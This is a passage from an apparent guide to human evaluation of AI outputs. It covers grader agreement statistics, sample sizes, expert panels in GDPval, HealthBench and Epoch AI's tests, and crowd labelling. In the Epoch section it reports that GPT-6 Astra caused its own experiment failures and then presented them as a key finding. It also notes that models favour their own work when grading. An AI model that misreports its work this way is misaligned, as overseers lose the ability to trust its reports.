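| **Grader A passes** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Grader A fails** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 replies, so their raw agreement is 80%. But both pass most replies, and two people who do that will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts this luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

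Each grader passes 80% of the replies. If they gave those passes at random, both would pass a reply 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so chance agreement is 68%. The graders actually agree on 80% of the replies, which makes kappa (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

The table shows why kappa is so much lower than the raw agreement of 80%. Of the 20 replies that grader A failed, grader B failed only 10. For a team looking for failures, that disagreement matters more than the agreement on the 70 replies both graders passed. If the graders had agreed on 40 passes and 40 fails, raw agreement would still be 80%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.60.

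For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) had two people check whether research papers explained what their automatic metrics measured. The two agreed 77.6% of the time, slightly less than the retailer's graders, but their kappa was higher, at 0.49, because their yes and no answers were more evenly balanced. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the table behind it. It is also imprecise when the sample is small. With 100 replies, the retailer's kappa of 0.38 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.62.

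Cohen's kappa works for two graders who have both labelled everything. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha accepts any number of graders and missing labels, so five people can each grade a different part of the sample, provided enough outputs are graded by more than one person. On an ordered scale, it can also treat a 3 and a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. For the retailer's two graders, alpha is also about 0.38.

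On a rating scale, measured agreement depends heavily on how near misses are counted. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), two people rated the political leaning of 95 passages on a five-point scale. They chose the same point 62.1% of the time and were within one point of each other 89.5% of the time, and alpha was 0.60. Plain kappa counts every near miss as complete disagreement. This partly explains why the two human graders in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reached 0.68 when the researchers merged five levels into two, but only 0.45 or 0.54 (the paper gives both figures) on the original five.

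Pairwise comparisons have a similar complication because graders may call a tie. *MindTailor* (2026) cites an influential 2023 study in which people agreed about 63% of the time when ties counted as an answer and 81% without them. The higher figure leaves out every comparison that either person called a tie, and those are probably the hardest.

### When graders agree almost perfectly

Human graders agreed almost completely on MKA. Three experts independently checked agents' files from 50 tasks against the rubric, without knowing which model had made each file. Any two of them gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.996.

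Singh and colleagues say they expected this because the criteria are objective. A typical criterion gives the correct value and how far the answer may differ from it, or names a field the file must contain. The study covered only criteria with weights of 3 to 5, so it didn't test agreement on the least important ones.

Experts made most of the judgements on MKA before the grading. For each task, an expert spent three to eight hours gathering the files, solving the task and writing the rubric, and a second expert reviewed the result. The 0.996 shows that experts apply a finished rubric in the same way, but three experts writing their own rubrics might have disagreed about what to include.

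Agreement is much lower when graders must form an overall judgement. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, experts who compared whole pieces of work agreed 71% of the time. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which four people rated on a five-point scale how far they endorsed restricting rights in 20 scenarios. Pairs of raters chose the same point 21% of the time and were within one point 60% of the time. The paper calls this moderate agreement, but ratings picked at random would match 20% of the time and be within one point 52% of the time.

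The retailer can make some criteria more like MKA's, for example by replacing "the refund information is correct" with "the reply gives a waiting time of five working days", which leaves very little room for argument. Graders will still disagree about whether an apology sounds sincere.

### Error or difference of opinion

Some disagreements are mistakes, and others come from unclear instructions or a real difference in what people value. An agreement statistic combines all of these. Mei and colleagues warn that it can't separate genuine subjectivity from badly designed questions.

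*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that evaluations of generated text often left their criteria undefined or gave graders vague instructions. It also compares how three papers asked LLM judges to rate fluency on the same set of summaries. One paper supplied its own definition, one supplied none, and their scales ran from 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, although the original human graders had used 1 to 5.

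The retailer's two graders can resolve most of their 20 disagreements by going through them together. If grader B passed the kettle reply because she hadn't checked the refund policy, she made an error and will probably change her label. If the two understood "asks for something the customer has already provided" differently, the team should rewrite the criterion. Some disagreements will remain even when both graders have the same facts and read the criterion the same way. For example, one may think a cheerful tone helps an angry customer while the other finds it insulting.

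The direction of the disagreements is also informative. In the example, each grader failed ten replies that the other passed. If grader A had failed all 20 disputed replies, she would be the stricter grader, and the two could discuss where to draw the line. Kappa would barely change, rising from 0.38 to 0.41, so it is a poor guide to the direction of the disagreements.

A majority vote among several graders works well against careless errors but poorly for differences of opinion, because it removes the minority view from the results. When one user found a chatbot patronising, the developers who saw nothing wrong with it would have outvoted her. If opinions differ, the retailer has to decide whose view counts for its product or report the groups' scores separately. The overview *Natural Language Generation* (2025) questions whether a text has an objective quality for graders to agree on.

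High agreement can also hide a shared mistake. Chehbouni and colleagues use a distinction from the social sciences between reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent the scores are when people repeat the measurement, and validity is how well the scores measure what they are supposed to. Two graders who both believe refunds take 24 hours will agree about the kettle reply and both be wrong.

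### How many outputs to grade

If 35 of 50 replies pass, the pass rate is 70%, but a different 50 replies would have given a slightly different figure. The usual 95% margin of error for a pass rate *p* on *n* replies is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or about 13 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%.

| Outputs graded | Margin either way at a 70% pass rate |
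|---|---|
| 50 | 13 points |
| 100 | 9 points |
| 200 | 6 points |
| 400 | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |

A team has to grade four times as many outputs to halve the margin of error. Fifty outputs are enough to show that an assistant is far from ready, but too few to distinguish a score of 70% from one of 75%.

The formula stops working near 0% and 100%. If all 50 replies pass, it gives a margin of zero, even though a sample of 50 can easily miss a rare failure.

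The margin of error covers only the chance variation in which inputs were sampled. It doesn't include graders' mistakes, and it applies only to inputs like those in the sample. If a language model wrote the customers' messages, the retailer has measured how well the assistant answers invented messages, and it may do worse with real customers.

### Comparing two versions on the same inputs

The retailer often cares more about whether a change helped than about the exact pass rate. It can find out whether the change helped with far fewer outputs if it runs the old and new versions on the same inputs.

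Suppose the developers rewrite the instructions and test both versions on the same 100 messages. With the old version 70 replies pass, and with the new one 79 do. If each version had been tested on a different set of 100 messages, the 9-point difference would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the new version might well be no better. But because the messages were the same, the developers can also compare the two grades for each one. Twelve went from fail to pass, three went from pass to fail, and 85 kept their grade.

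If the change had made no difference, each of the 15 replies whose grade changed would have been as likely to get worse as to get better, like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more heads in 15 tosses is 576/32,768, or about 1.8%. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.035. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the developers have reasonable evidence of an improvement. This method is the exact form of McNemar's test.

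Pairing helps because some messages are easy and others hard for both versions, and this variation cancels out. In the example, the margin on the 9-point difference shrinks from 12 points to about 7. To get the same precision with separate messages, the retailer would need about 265 for each version.

MKA's published results, graded by an LLM judge, show the same effect. On the harder criteria, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54.3% and GPT-6 Astra 50.2%, each with a margin of error of a little over 3 points, so the two ranges overlap. Compared task by task, Carbon was ahead by 4.1 points, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 7.1, which excludes zero.

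A paired comparison can still mislead if the retailer isn't careful about a few things:

- The same person should grade both replies to a message in the same session, without knowing which version wrote which. Otherwise criteria drift or a preference for the new version could produce the difference.
- The messages shouldn't all be ones the old version failed. An assistant's replies vary from run to run, so some of those would pass on a second attempt even if nobody had changed anything.
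- If the developers test 20 useless changes, they should expect about one of them to reach a p-value below 0.05 by luck.

The team can also estimate beforehand how many messages it needs, using what statisticians call a power analysis. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80%, the retailer would need about 290 separate messages for each version. If it tests both versions on the same messages, and the change fixes 15% of replies and spoils 5%, about 155 are enough. None of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed used a power analysis to choose a sample size.

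### More outputs or more graders

Suppose the retailer can pay for 300 judgements. It could have three people grade each of 100 replies, or one person grade each of 300. If the pass rate is 70%, the kappa between graders is 0.38 and the retailer assigns graders at random, the margins are:

| Plan | Judgements | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| 100 replies, one grader each | 100 | 9.0 points |
| 100 replies, three graders each | 300 | 6.9 points |
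| 300 replies, one grader each | 300 | 5.2 points |

For an average score, it is better to grade more replies than to add graders for each reply. Extra graders average out disagreements about a particular reply, but the 100 replies in the sample may still happen to be easy or hard ones. Even with an unlimited number of graders, the margin for 100 replies couldn't fall below 5.5 points.

It is worth paying for more graders per output when each label has to be right, as when a team will use the labels to test an LLM judge. One way to get such labels is to combine several cheap crowd labels for each output. Extra graders also make sense when outputs are scarce, for instance because each run of an agent takes hours.

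A single grader may be unusually strict, and having that person grade more replies won't correct for it. The retailer can reduce this risk without buying more judgements by dividing the 300 replies among several people. If two people grade the same 50 replies, the team can also measure how closely they agree.

Researchers usually choose small panels. Mei and colleagues found a median of three graders and 170 outputs among the papers that gave figures. The number of outputs ranged from 10 to 23,040.

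### How well human evaluations are reported and repeated

To learn from published human evaluations, or compare their own results with them, readers need to know how the researchers carried them out. Mei and colleagues listed 20 details that a paper could report, such as the graders' instructions, recruitment and pay. More than half of the papers reported seven or fewer. Only about half described the guidelines for graders, and 9% reported statistics such as confidence intervals. The number of graders was missing from 23%. Of the papers with more than one grader, 51% reported agreement between graders.

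These figures make the papers' reporting look better than it was, because a paper got credit for any information on a point, however thin. The review's own reporting is also flawed, since it gives two different sets of agreement figures for its annotators. It covers only academic papers, and a product team's internal records could be better or worse.

Yang and colleagues used LLMs to analyse 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. They found that the share with any human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, while the share with an LLM judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. But once the analysis accounted for year, task and conference, papers with an LLM judge were more likely than others to include human evaluation.

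Poor reporting makes it hard to repeat an evaluation. The ReproHum project set out to have several laboratories repeat published human evaluations and compare the results. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) describe the first attempt in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*. They started with 116 suitable papers from 2018 to 2022 and found that outsiders could have repeated fewer than 5% of them from public information. They wrote to the authors and got replies about 39% of the papers, but obtained complete details for experiments from only 15 papers (13%). They chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws, errors or bugs in five.

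The project then changed its plan. It corrected and standardised experiments where necessary before laboratories repeated them. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) collect the results in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*. Some evaluations gave almost the same answer again, and others gave a completely different one:

| What graders judged | Format | Graders, original and repeat | Result of the repeat |
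|---|---|---|---|
| Which text was closest in meaning to the original | Pairwise comparison | Unknown; 120 in each of two repeats | Same order of systems both times |
| How informative summaries were | Best and worst of four | 7 and 7 | Nearly identical scores |
| How readable questions about children's stories were | 1-to-5 scale | 5 and 5 | All averages fell by 0.6 to 0.9 points, but the order stayed the same |
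| How well a rewritten sentence kept its meaning | 0-to-100 slider | 6 and 6 | The system that had come first came last |
| Whether scientific definitions contained errors | Yes or no | 2 and 2 | Error rates of 16%, 33% and 67% became 57%, 51% and 54% |

Belz and colleagues compare such results using a coefficient of variation, which measures how widely the original and repeated scores spread around their average. They call values up to about 10 good and those above about 30 poor. By that standard, 8 of the 26 experiments from 2023 to 2025 were good, 13 were medium and 5 were poor. Authors had supplied detailed information for these experiments, so typical published evaluations may do worse.

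Relative judgements, such as pairwise comparisons, averaged 16.35, compared with 23.06 for direct ratings. The two worst results came from experiments in which graders counted things, such as factual errors or redundancies. Of the 14 experiments with seven or more graders, 13 had values below 23.

These patterns support simple comparisons and larger panels, but they don't prove that either causes better results, because the experiments differed in many ways at once. The two pairwise studies that repeated best also had over 100 graders in each repeat. One study with a seven-point scale and 60 graders repeated very well, while the yes-or-no question about scientific definitions, with two graders, repeated badly.

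The readability study is the most relevant to the retailer. Both groups of graders ranked the systems in the same order, although the second group gave lower marks throughout. If the retailer's average rating falls after a change of graders, it can mix old replies into each round to check whether the new graders are simply stricter.

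## How expert evaluation is organised

The retailer also has to decide who grades its assistant and who settles disagreements. When grading requires professional knowledge, teams choose people who have it, called expert graders. For refund complaints, an expert is someone who has handled them for years.

### One expert with the final say

*AI Evals* recommends that a team start with the smallest arrangement, a single domain expert who understands its users and has the final say on quality. Husain and Shankar call this person the "benevolent dictator". Whenever the team makes a significant change, someone spends about 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs. Husain and Shankar present this as a minimum setup for teams that would otherwise build evaluation software before reading any outputs.

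Suppose the retailer gives the role to its head of customer service. If she decides that a reply mustn't blame the courier, the developers can change the instructions the same day. They don't need a meeting to agree on a label, and a later LLM judge has one standard to match instead of a mixture of several.

Thirty minutes for 20 to 50 outputs allows 36 to 90 seconds each, which is enough to grade a short output, such as a reply about a parcel, but not a contract or a trace with 40 steps.

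The main risk is that nobody notices the expert's blind spots. The head of customer service knows the refund policy by heart, so she may not see that a reply would confuse a first-time customer. With one set of labels, the team also can't measure agreement between graders. She could grade 30 old replies again after a few weeks to check her consistency, but if she is wrong about the policy, she'll be wrong both times. It is safer to occasionally have a second person grade 50 of the same replies independently.

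Epoch AI's research on automating its own work also began with one grader. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents tasks from his own job and graded the results himself. The agents failed every task. Ho knew better than anyone what he would have accepted, but his grades reflected only one job and one person's standards.

### Organising a panel

A panel makes more sense when mistakes have serious consequences, when users differ so much that no one person understands them all, or when outsiders have to trust the result. Suppose the retailer asks three experienced support agents to grade 300 replies.

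1. **Screening.** Each candidate grades a few replies with known faults. Years of experience don't guarantee that someone will notice a false promise in a friendly message.
2. **Draft rubric.** The developers turn their failure modes into criteria, with an example of a pass and a fail for each.
3. **Shared batch.** All three graders read the same 40 replies alone and write a short reason for each fail.
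4. **Agreement.** The team measures agreement before the graders talk to each other. Suppose they are unanimous on 28 replies and split two to one on 12. In a split, one of the three pairs agrees, so average agreement between pairs is (28 + 12/3)/40, or 80%. Kappa then corrects this for chance.
5. **Discussion.** The graders go through the 12 disputed replies. In five cases someone had overlooked a fact, in four they had read a criterion differently, and in three they simply disagreed about tone.
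6. **Revised rubric.** The developers rewrite the unclear criteria, and the graders test them on 40 new replies. The old batch would no longer be a fair test, because everyone remembers the discussion. This time they split on only five replies, and agreement rises to 92%.
7. **Main grading.** Of the remaining 220 replies, each grader gets 60 alone. All three grade the other 40, which the team mixes in unmarked to see whether agreement lasts.
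8. **Adjudication.** The head of customer service decides the disputed cases after reading the reasons, without knowing who wrote them.

The team should keep the graders' original labels as well as the final ones, because adjudication leaves each reply with a single label that doesn't show whether the graders disagreed. When the head of customer service settles a dispute about tone, the decision sets a policy, and the retailer should record it as one.

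The graders should also work blind, without knowing which version of the assistant wrote a reply or how their colleagues graded it, and they should see the replies in random order.

Some work requires stricter screening than other work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional tasks from OpenAI, required at least four years in the occupation and a record of promotion and management. Candidates then had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Those who joined had 14 years of experience on average. To check university exam questions for factual errors, *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used more than 30 graduate students who knew the subjects. Two of them reviewed each question independently.

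### Saving the experts' time

Expert graders usually have another job, so the developers should do everything that doesn't need expertise. If the head of customer service spends three minutes grading each reply, including one minute finding the order in another system, 100 replies take her five hours, of which an hour and 40 minutes is searching.

Reviewers can avoid most of the searching if one screen shows the conversation, the customer's photo, the order record and the refund policy side by side. Husain and Shankar suggest a notebook (a document that runs code) or a simple custom interface that a developer builds with an AI coding assistant. The screen also needs to show each trace's intermediate steps.

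In a think-aloud session, the expert grades replies while saying what she is looking at and why, and a developer takes notes. She might get through only ten replies in an hour, but the developer hears reasons that a pass or fail label wouldn't record. For example, she may stop at a polite and correct reply and say that she would never offer a voucher before the refund has arrived, because angry customers take it as a trick. The developer can write that down as a criterion and check the wording with her later.

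Questions such as "What are you checking now?" work better than "Is the tone too cheerful?", which suggests an answer. The listener can still influence the grades, so the team shouldn't use labels from these sessions to measure agreement.

### Comparing finished work in GDPval

GDPval applies expert grading to much longer outputs. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy, and a professional needs seven hours on average to complete one. The outputs include slide decks, spreadsheets and design files. Each task is based on something a professional had produced, and an average of five people reviewed each task. The experts graded only the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, five for each occupation.

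A grader from the relevant occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the pieces and explained the ranking. This let OpenAI calculate how often experts preferred a model's work to a human professional's. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total for each model, or 13,860 for all seven models in the study. If each comparison had taken a separate hour, the grading would have required more than seven years of full-time work, though experts could save time by ranking several pieces together.

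Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with experts rating its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. Much stronger models have come out since 2025, so the figure now matters mainly for how OpenAI obtained it.

The blinding was incomplete because OpenAI removed model names from the files but left stylistic clues. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert with a strong opinion of one of the companies could have recognised its model.

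The written explanations also helped the researchers work out what to change, which they couldn't have learned from a win rate alone. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the explanations by theme and found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions. The researchers then told GPT-5 to turn its files into images and check the layout before finishing. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, the share of its PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often.

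Because this kind of grading is expensive, OpenAI also trained an LLM judge to make the same comparisons. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI made the judge public but still recommends human experts, and it doesn't provide the judge's results for every task.

### Reusing physicians' judgement in HealthBench

GDPval's experts have to start grading again for every new model. With HealthBench, released in May 2025, OpenAI tried to collect expert judgement once and reuse it. The benchmark contains 5,000 health conversations, some with members of the public and some with health professionals. For each conversation, physicians wrote down what a good answer should include and avoid. The 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria, or about ten per conversation.

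HealthBench scores answers with a weighted rubric, but each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and only the positive ones count towards the total available. Suppose a woman writes that her father's speech became slurred 20 minutes ago, and a physician sets these criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance at once | 10 | Yes | No |
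| Says that it could be a stroke | 5 | No | Yes |
| Tells her to note when it started | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests waiting to see if it passes | −9 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | out of 19 | 14 (74%) | 0 (0%) |

Without the negative criterion, answer B would get 9 of 19 points, or 47%, for advice that could lead to the father's death. Negative points are one way to make the score reflect a serious failure even when the answer gets smaller things right.

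An LLM judge, originally GPT-4.1, decides which criteria an answer meets, so OpenAI can grade a new model's answers without asking a physician to read them. The judge's task is easier than in GDPval, because it checks one specific point at a time and the physicians have already decided what matters. OpenAI found that the judge's verdicts matched physicians' verdicts about as well as physicians' verdicts matched each other.

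One physician's criteria may still reflect personal preference, so OpenAI released a smaller version, HealthBench Consensus. It uses only 34 criteria and applies each one to a conversation only if several physicians agreed that it was relevant. Another version, HealthBench Hard, has 1,000 conversations that were especially difficult for models.

The physicians also had to anticipate what could go wrong. If a future model makes a dangerous suggestion none of them thought of, the rubric has no criterion for deducting points. Someone with medical knowledge has to keep reading a sample of new answers and add criteria for any new faults. The retailer would face the same problem if it wrote a rubric for its assistant and then stopped reading replies.

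### Grading models as employees at Epoch AI

Epoch AI held models to the standard it sets for its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round of this evaluation, from October 2026. Six models received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and experiment design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

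The score is the share of rubric items that the work met, and 100% means Epoch could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision. A model may also earn its points on the easier items. For example, it might propose promising research directions but fail to design a workable experiment.

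One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why the grader needed to understand the work. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The report could have looked reasonable to a reader who didn't ask why so many answers were missing.

In November, Hong tested six models again, including the newly released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The two were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable's score as 174, a record. But when people graded the work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable. The index would not have shown this gap to someone choosing between them for Epoch's kind of work.

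The hand grading also showed that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They did better on narrower work, and two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

The models were poor judges of their own work and preferred it to better human work. If Epoch had let them grade, it would have overestimated the quality of their work. More capable models may not solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability didn't reduce models' preference for their own output and sometimes increased it.

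Epoch's percentages need careful interpretation because they are based on few tasks, all from one organisation with its own house style. Epoch marked down a chart by Fable 5.1 for clutter that another employer might have accepted. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. Keeping that task would have raised the average, so the reported average understates how much of Epoch's work the models can already do.

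### What 71% agreement means

GDPval's experts agreed with each other in only 71% of cases, even though people often call expert judgement the gold standard for evaluation. An expert and the LLM judge agreed in 66%. If nobody calls a tie and each side wins about half the time, chance alone would produce 50% agreement. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, is then 0.42 between experts and 0.32 between an expert and the judge. The judge therefore has only about three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance, a bigger difference than the raw percentages show.

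How much to trust a single expert depends on why the experts disagree. One possibility is that every comparison has a right answer and experts sometimes get it wrong. If each is right with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.71

This gives a *q*, the probability that one expert judges a comparison correctly, of about 0.82. A majority of three experts would be right 92% of the time.

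Alternatively, many comparisons may have no right answer. Suppose 42% have a clear winner that every expert recognises, and the other 58% are matters of taste on which each expert's choice is effectively a coin toss. Two experts would again agree 71% of the time, since 0.42 + 0.58/2 = 0.71. On the disputed comparisons, a majority vote would only record which preference happened to get two votes.

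Using three graders doesn't tell the two explanations apart, because all three would agree in 56.5% of cases under either one. The experts' written reasons are more useful, because they can show whether someone overlooked an error or preferred another style. Both explanations are probably partly true.

If the first explanation is right, an LLM judge could exceed 71% agreement. A judge that was always right would agree with a single expert 82% of the time, more often than two experts agree with each other. The judge that reached 66% agreement would be right in about 75% of comparisons. Agreement also depends heavily on the task. In LLMEval-Fair, Zhang and colleagues report 90% agreement between their LLM judge and human experts, but their judge graded answers to exam questions, where correctness counted most.

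Experts' mistakes partly cancel out when averaged over many tasks, but they also pull every win rate towards 50%. A model that did better work than the human on 20% of tasks would appear to win about 31% of them (0.20 × 0.82 + 0.80 × 0.18). GDPval's grading can therefore make a weak model look better than it is. It is still good evidence when two models' win rates are far apart, but much weaker evidence of whether one particular report is better than another, or of how well models do in a single occupation, which has only five tasks.

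### What experts miss

An expert with an hour to compare pieces of work that take seven hours to produce can't redo every calculation. She can see at once whether a slide is well laid out, but to check a figure she has to open the spreadsheet and follow the formulas. This may have affected GDPval's ranking, in which Claude Opus 4.1 came first. It was especially good at formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't test whether experts with more time would have ranked the models differently.

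A grader's speciality can matter as much as time. GDPval matched graders to tasks by occupation, but an occupation such as law covers many fields, and an employment lawyer may miss an error in a tax memo that a tax lawyer would spot. A heart specialist may likewise miss an error in advice about a child's rash. A panel should let graders mark an output as outside their knowledge and pass it to someone else instead of guessing.

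Experts also judge only the work that a task includes. GDPval's tasks come with full instructions and leave out work that depends on private information, special software or conversations with colleagues. Results can be very different on other kinds of tasks. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and 3D design, and human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best AI agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. That is still far below the 47.6% that an older model achieved on GDPval.

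Reviewers can also change the tasks. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* discusses APEX-Agents, for which bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers wrote tasks and rubrics. Part of the review used LLMs to make the tasks harder, and Epoch says it is unclear how much less like ordinary work this made them. Even if experts grade such tasks perfectly, an employer can learn little from the grades about how a system would handle a normal week's work.

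The retailer can measure what its own experts miss by planting faults in some replies. A developer takes 20 good replies, changes the refund period in each from five working days to 24 hours, and mixes them into the next batch. If the head of customer service passes four of them, she misses roughly one false promise in five. With only 20 replies, though, the true rate could be from about 6% to 44%. The developers can then show the correct refund period next to each reply, or write a code check for it and leave her to judge the tone.

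## How crowd evaluation is organised

Some of the grading the retailer gives its head of customer service doesn't need her knowledge of refunds. For example, almost anyone can see that the assistant asked for a photo the customer had already attached. For grading like this, a team can hire crowd workers, people who take small paid jobs through an online platform and usually have no professional knowledge of the task. Two of the best-known platforms are Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific.

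A crowd can grade thousands of replies in a few days. But the team never meets the workers, and some of them will click through the task without reading, so a crowd study needs more checks than an expert panel does.

### Preparing the task

Suppose the retailer wants to check 1,000 replies to find out how often its assistant asks for something the customer has already provided. The developers first split the work into tasks that take about a minute, each with one conversation and one yes-or-no question.

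How much crowd workers agree depends heavily on the type of question. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers labelled sentences from German restaurant reviews in two ways. In the easier version, they picked the sentence's topic from a fixed list, such as food or service, and said whether the opinion was positive or negative. In the harder version, they also marked the exact words that named the topic. On a scale where 100 means identical labels, agreement between workers was 79 for the easier version and 32 for the harder one. Many workers marked far too much text or split one phrase into several pieces. Agreement between two experts on the harder version was 72, though on a different set of sentences.

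The instructions should be short and include an example of each answer, but people can still misread them. In the same study, two students chose "neutral" for every topic that a sentence didn't mention, instead of leaving it blank, which lowered the students' agreement on the easier version to 63. The researchers then added a warning to the crowd workers' screen.

Next, the developers decide who may take part. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) recruited Prolific workers in the US or UK who spoke English as a first language, had attended college and had an approval rating of at least 95%. Approval ratings are a weaker filter than they seem. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021) cites an estimate that 95% of Mechanical Turk workers have a rating of 98% or higher, because clients rarely reject work. A short test on real examples is more informative.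 *TuringAdvice* (2020), which had workers compare advice written by people and by models, used a qualification exam and gave workers feedback.

The retailer should then run a small paid pilot to find out whether workers understand the question and how many of their labels are usable. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether people and language models can tell if "they" means one person or several, had to discard the answers of 23 of its 41 crowd workers. Those workers still had to be paid, which more than doubled the cost of each usable label.

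### Checking the workers

During the main round, the developers mix in some questions whose answers they already know. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* chose four such questions from examples that had drawn strong agreement in an earlier round. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), which had workers rate stories and summaries, put an attention check in every task and discarded responses that failed it. Easy questions catch people who aren't reading, but they don't show how well someone judges difficult cases.

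About half of the test replies should contain the fault. If eight out of ten are fine, a worker who marks every reply as fine scores 80%. If five are faulty and five are fine, a worker who clicks at random has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right, while a worker who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance.

Three or more workers should grade each reply, and the developers should limit how many replies one person can grade. In the experiments by Karpinska and colleagues, most workers rated only one or two stories, but a very small number rated over half of the stories.

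Afterwards the developers audit the results, starting with the time each worker took. The times the platform reports can be too long, because some workers open several tasks at once. For one worker, the platform reported an average of 360 seconds per story, but Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between submissions and found a median of 13 seconds. They discarded the ratings of everyone whose median was under 40 seconds, which on average was 42% of their ratings. Finally, the head of customer service should grade a random sample of the replies herself and compare her labels with the crowd's.

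### Combining the labels

The simplest way to combine several labels is a majority vote. If each worker is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority vote of three workers is right 78% of the time, and that of five workers 84%. But a majority vote counts the labels of careless and careful workers equally.

The Dawid-Skene method, which two statisticians published in 1979, takes these differences into account. According to *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019), they designed it to combine doctors' diagnoses. For pass/fail grading, it describes each worker by two rates, the share of real failures they catch and the share of good replies they pass. If the retailer knew the true labels, it could calculate these rates, and if it knew the rates, it could work out the most likely labels. It knows neither, so the method estimates both together:

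1. Take the majority vote as a provisional label for each reply.
2. Compare each worker's labels with the provisional ones to estimate their two rates.
3. Use the rates to recalculate the probability that each reply is a failure. Votes from workers who seem accurate now count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) explains that this is a form of the expectation-maximization algorithm, a standard way to estimate unobserved quantities.

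Suppose three workers, Ana, Ben and Cara, each grade the same 1,000 replies. The first estimates come from the majority vote, and the final ones from many repetitions:

| Worker | Failures caught, first estimate | Failures caught, final | Good replies passed, first estimate | Good replies passed, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 92% | 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Ben | 51% | 40% | 97% | 95% |
| Cara | 82% | 60% | 66% | 60% |

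Ana is careful, Ben is lenient and Cara does little better than chance. The majority vote overstated Cara's accuracy because her own votes helped to decide it. The estimated share of failures also rises, from 25.5% to 30%.

Now take a reply that Ana failed and the other two passed. The method compares two probabilities:

- The reply is a failure, Ana caught it and the others missed it: 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.065
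- The reply is good, Ana was wrong and the others were right: 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.040

The probability of a failure is therefore 0.065 / (0.065 + 0.040), or about 62%, although two of the three workers passed the reply. The same calculation gives a probability for every combination of votes:

| Ana | Ben | Cara | Replies | Majority vote | Probability of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
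| Fail | Fail | Fail | 66 | Fail | 98% |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | 45 | Fail | 95% |
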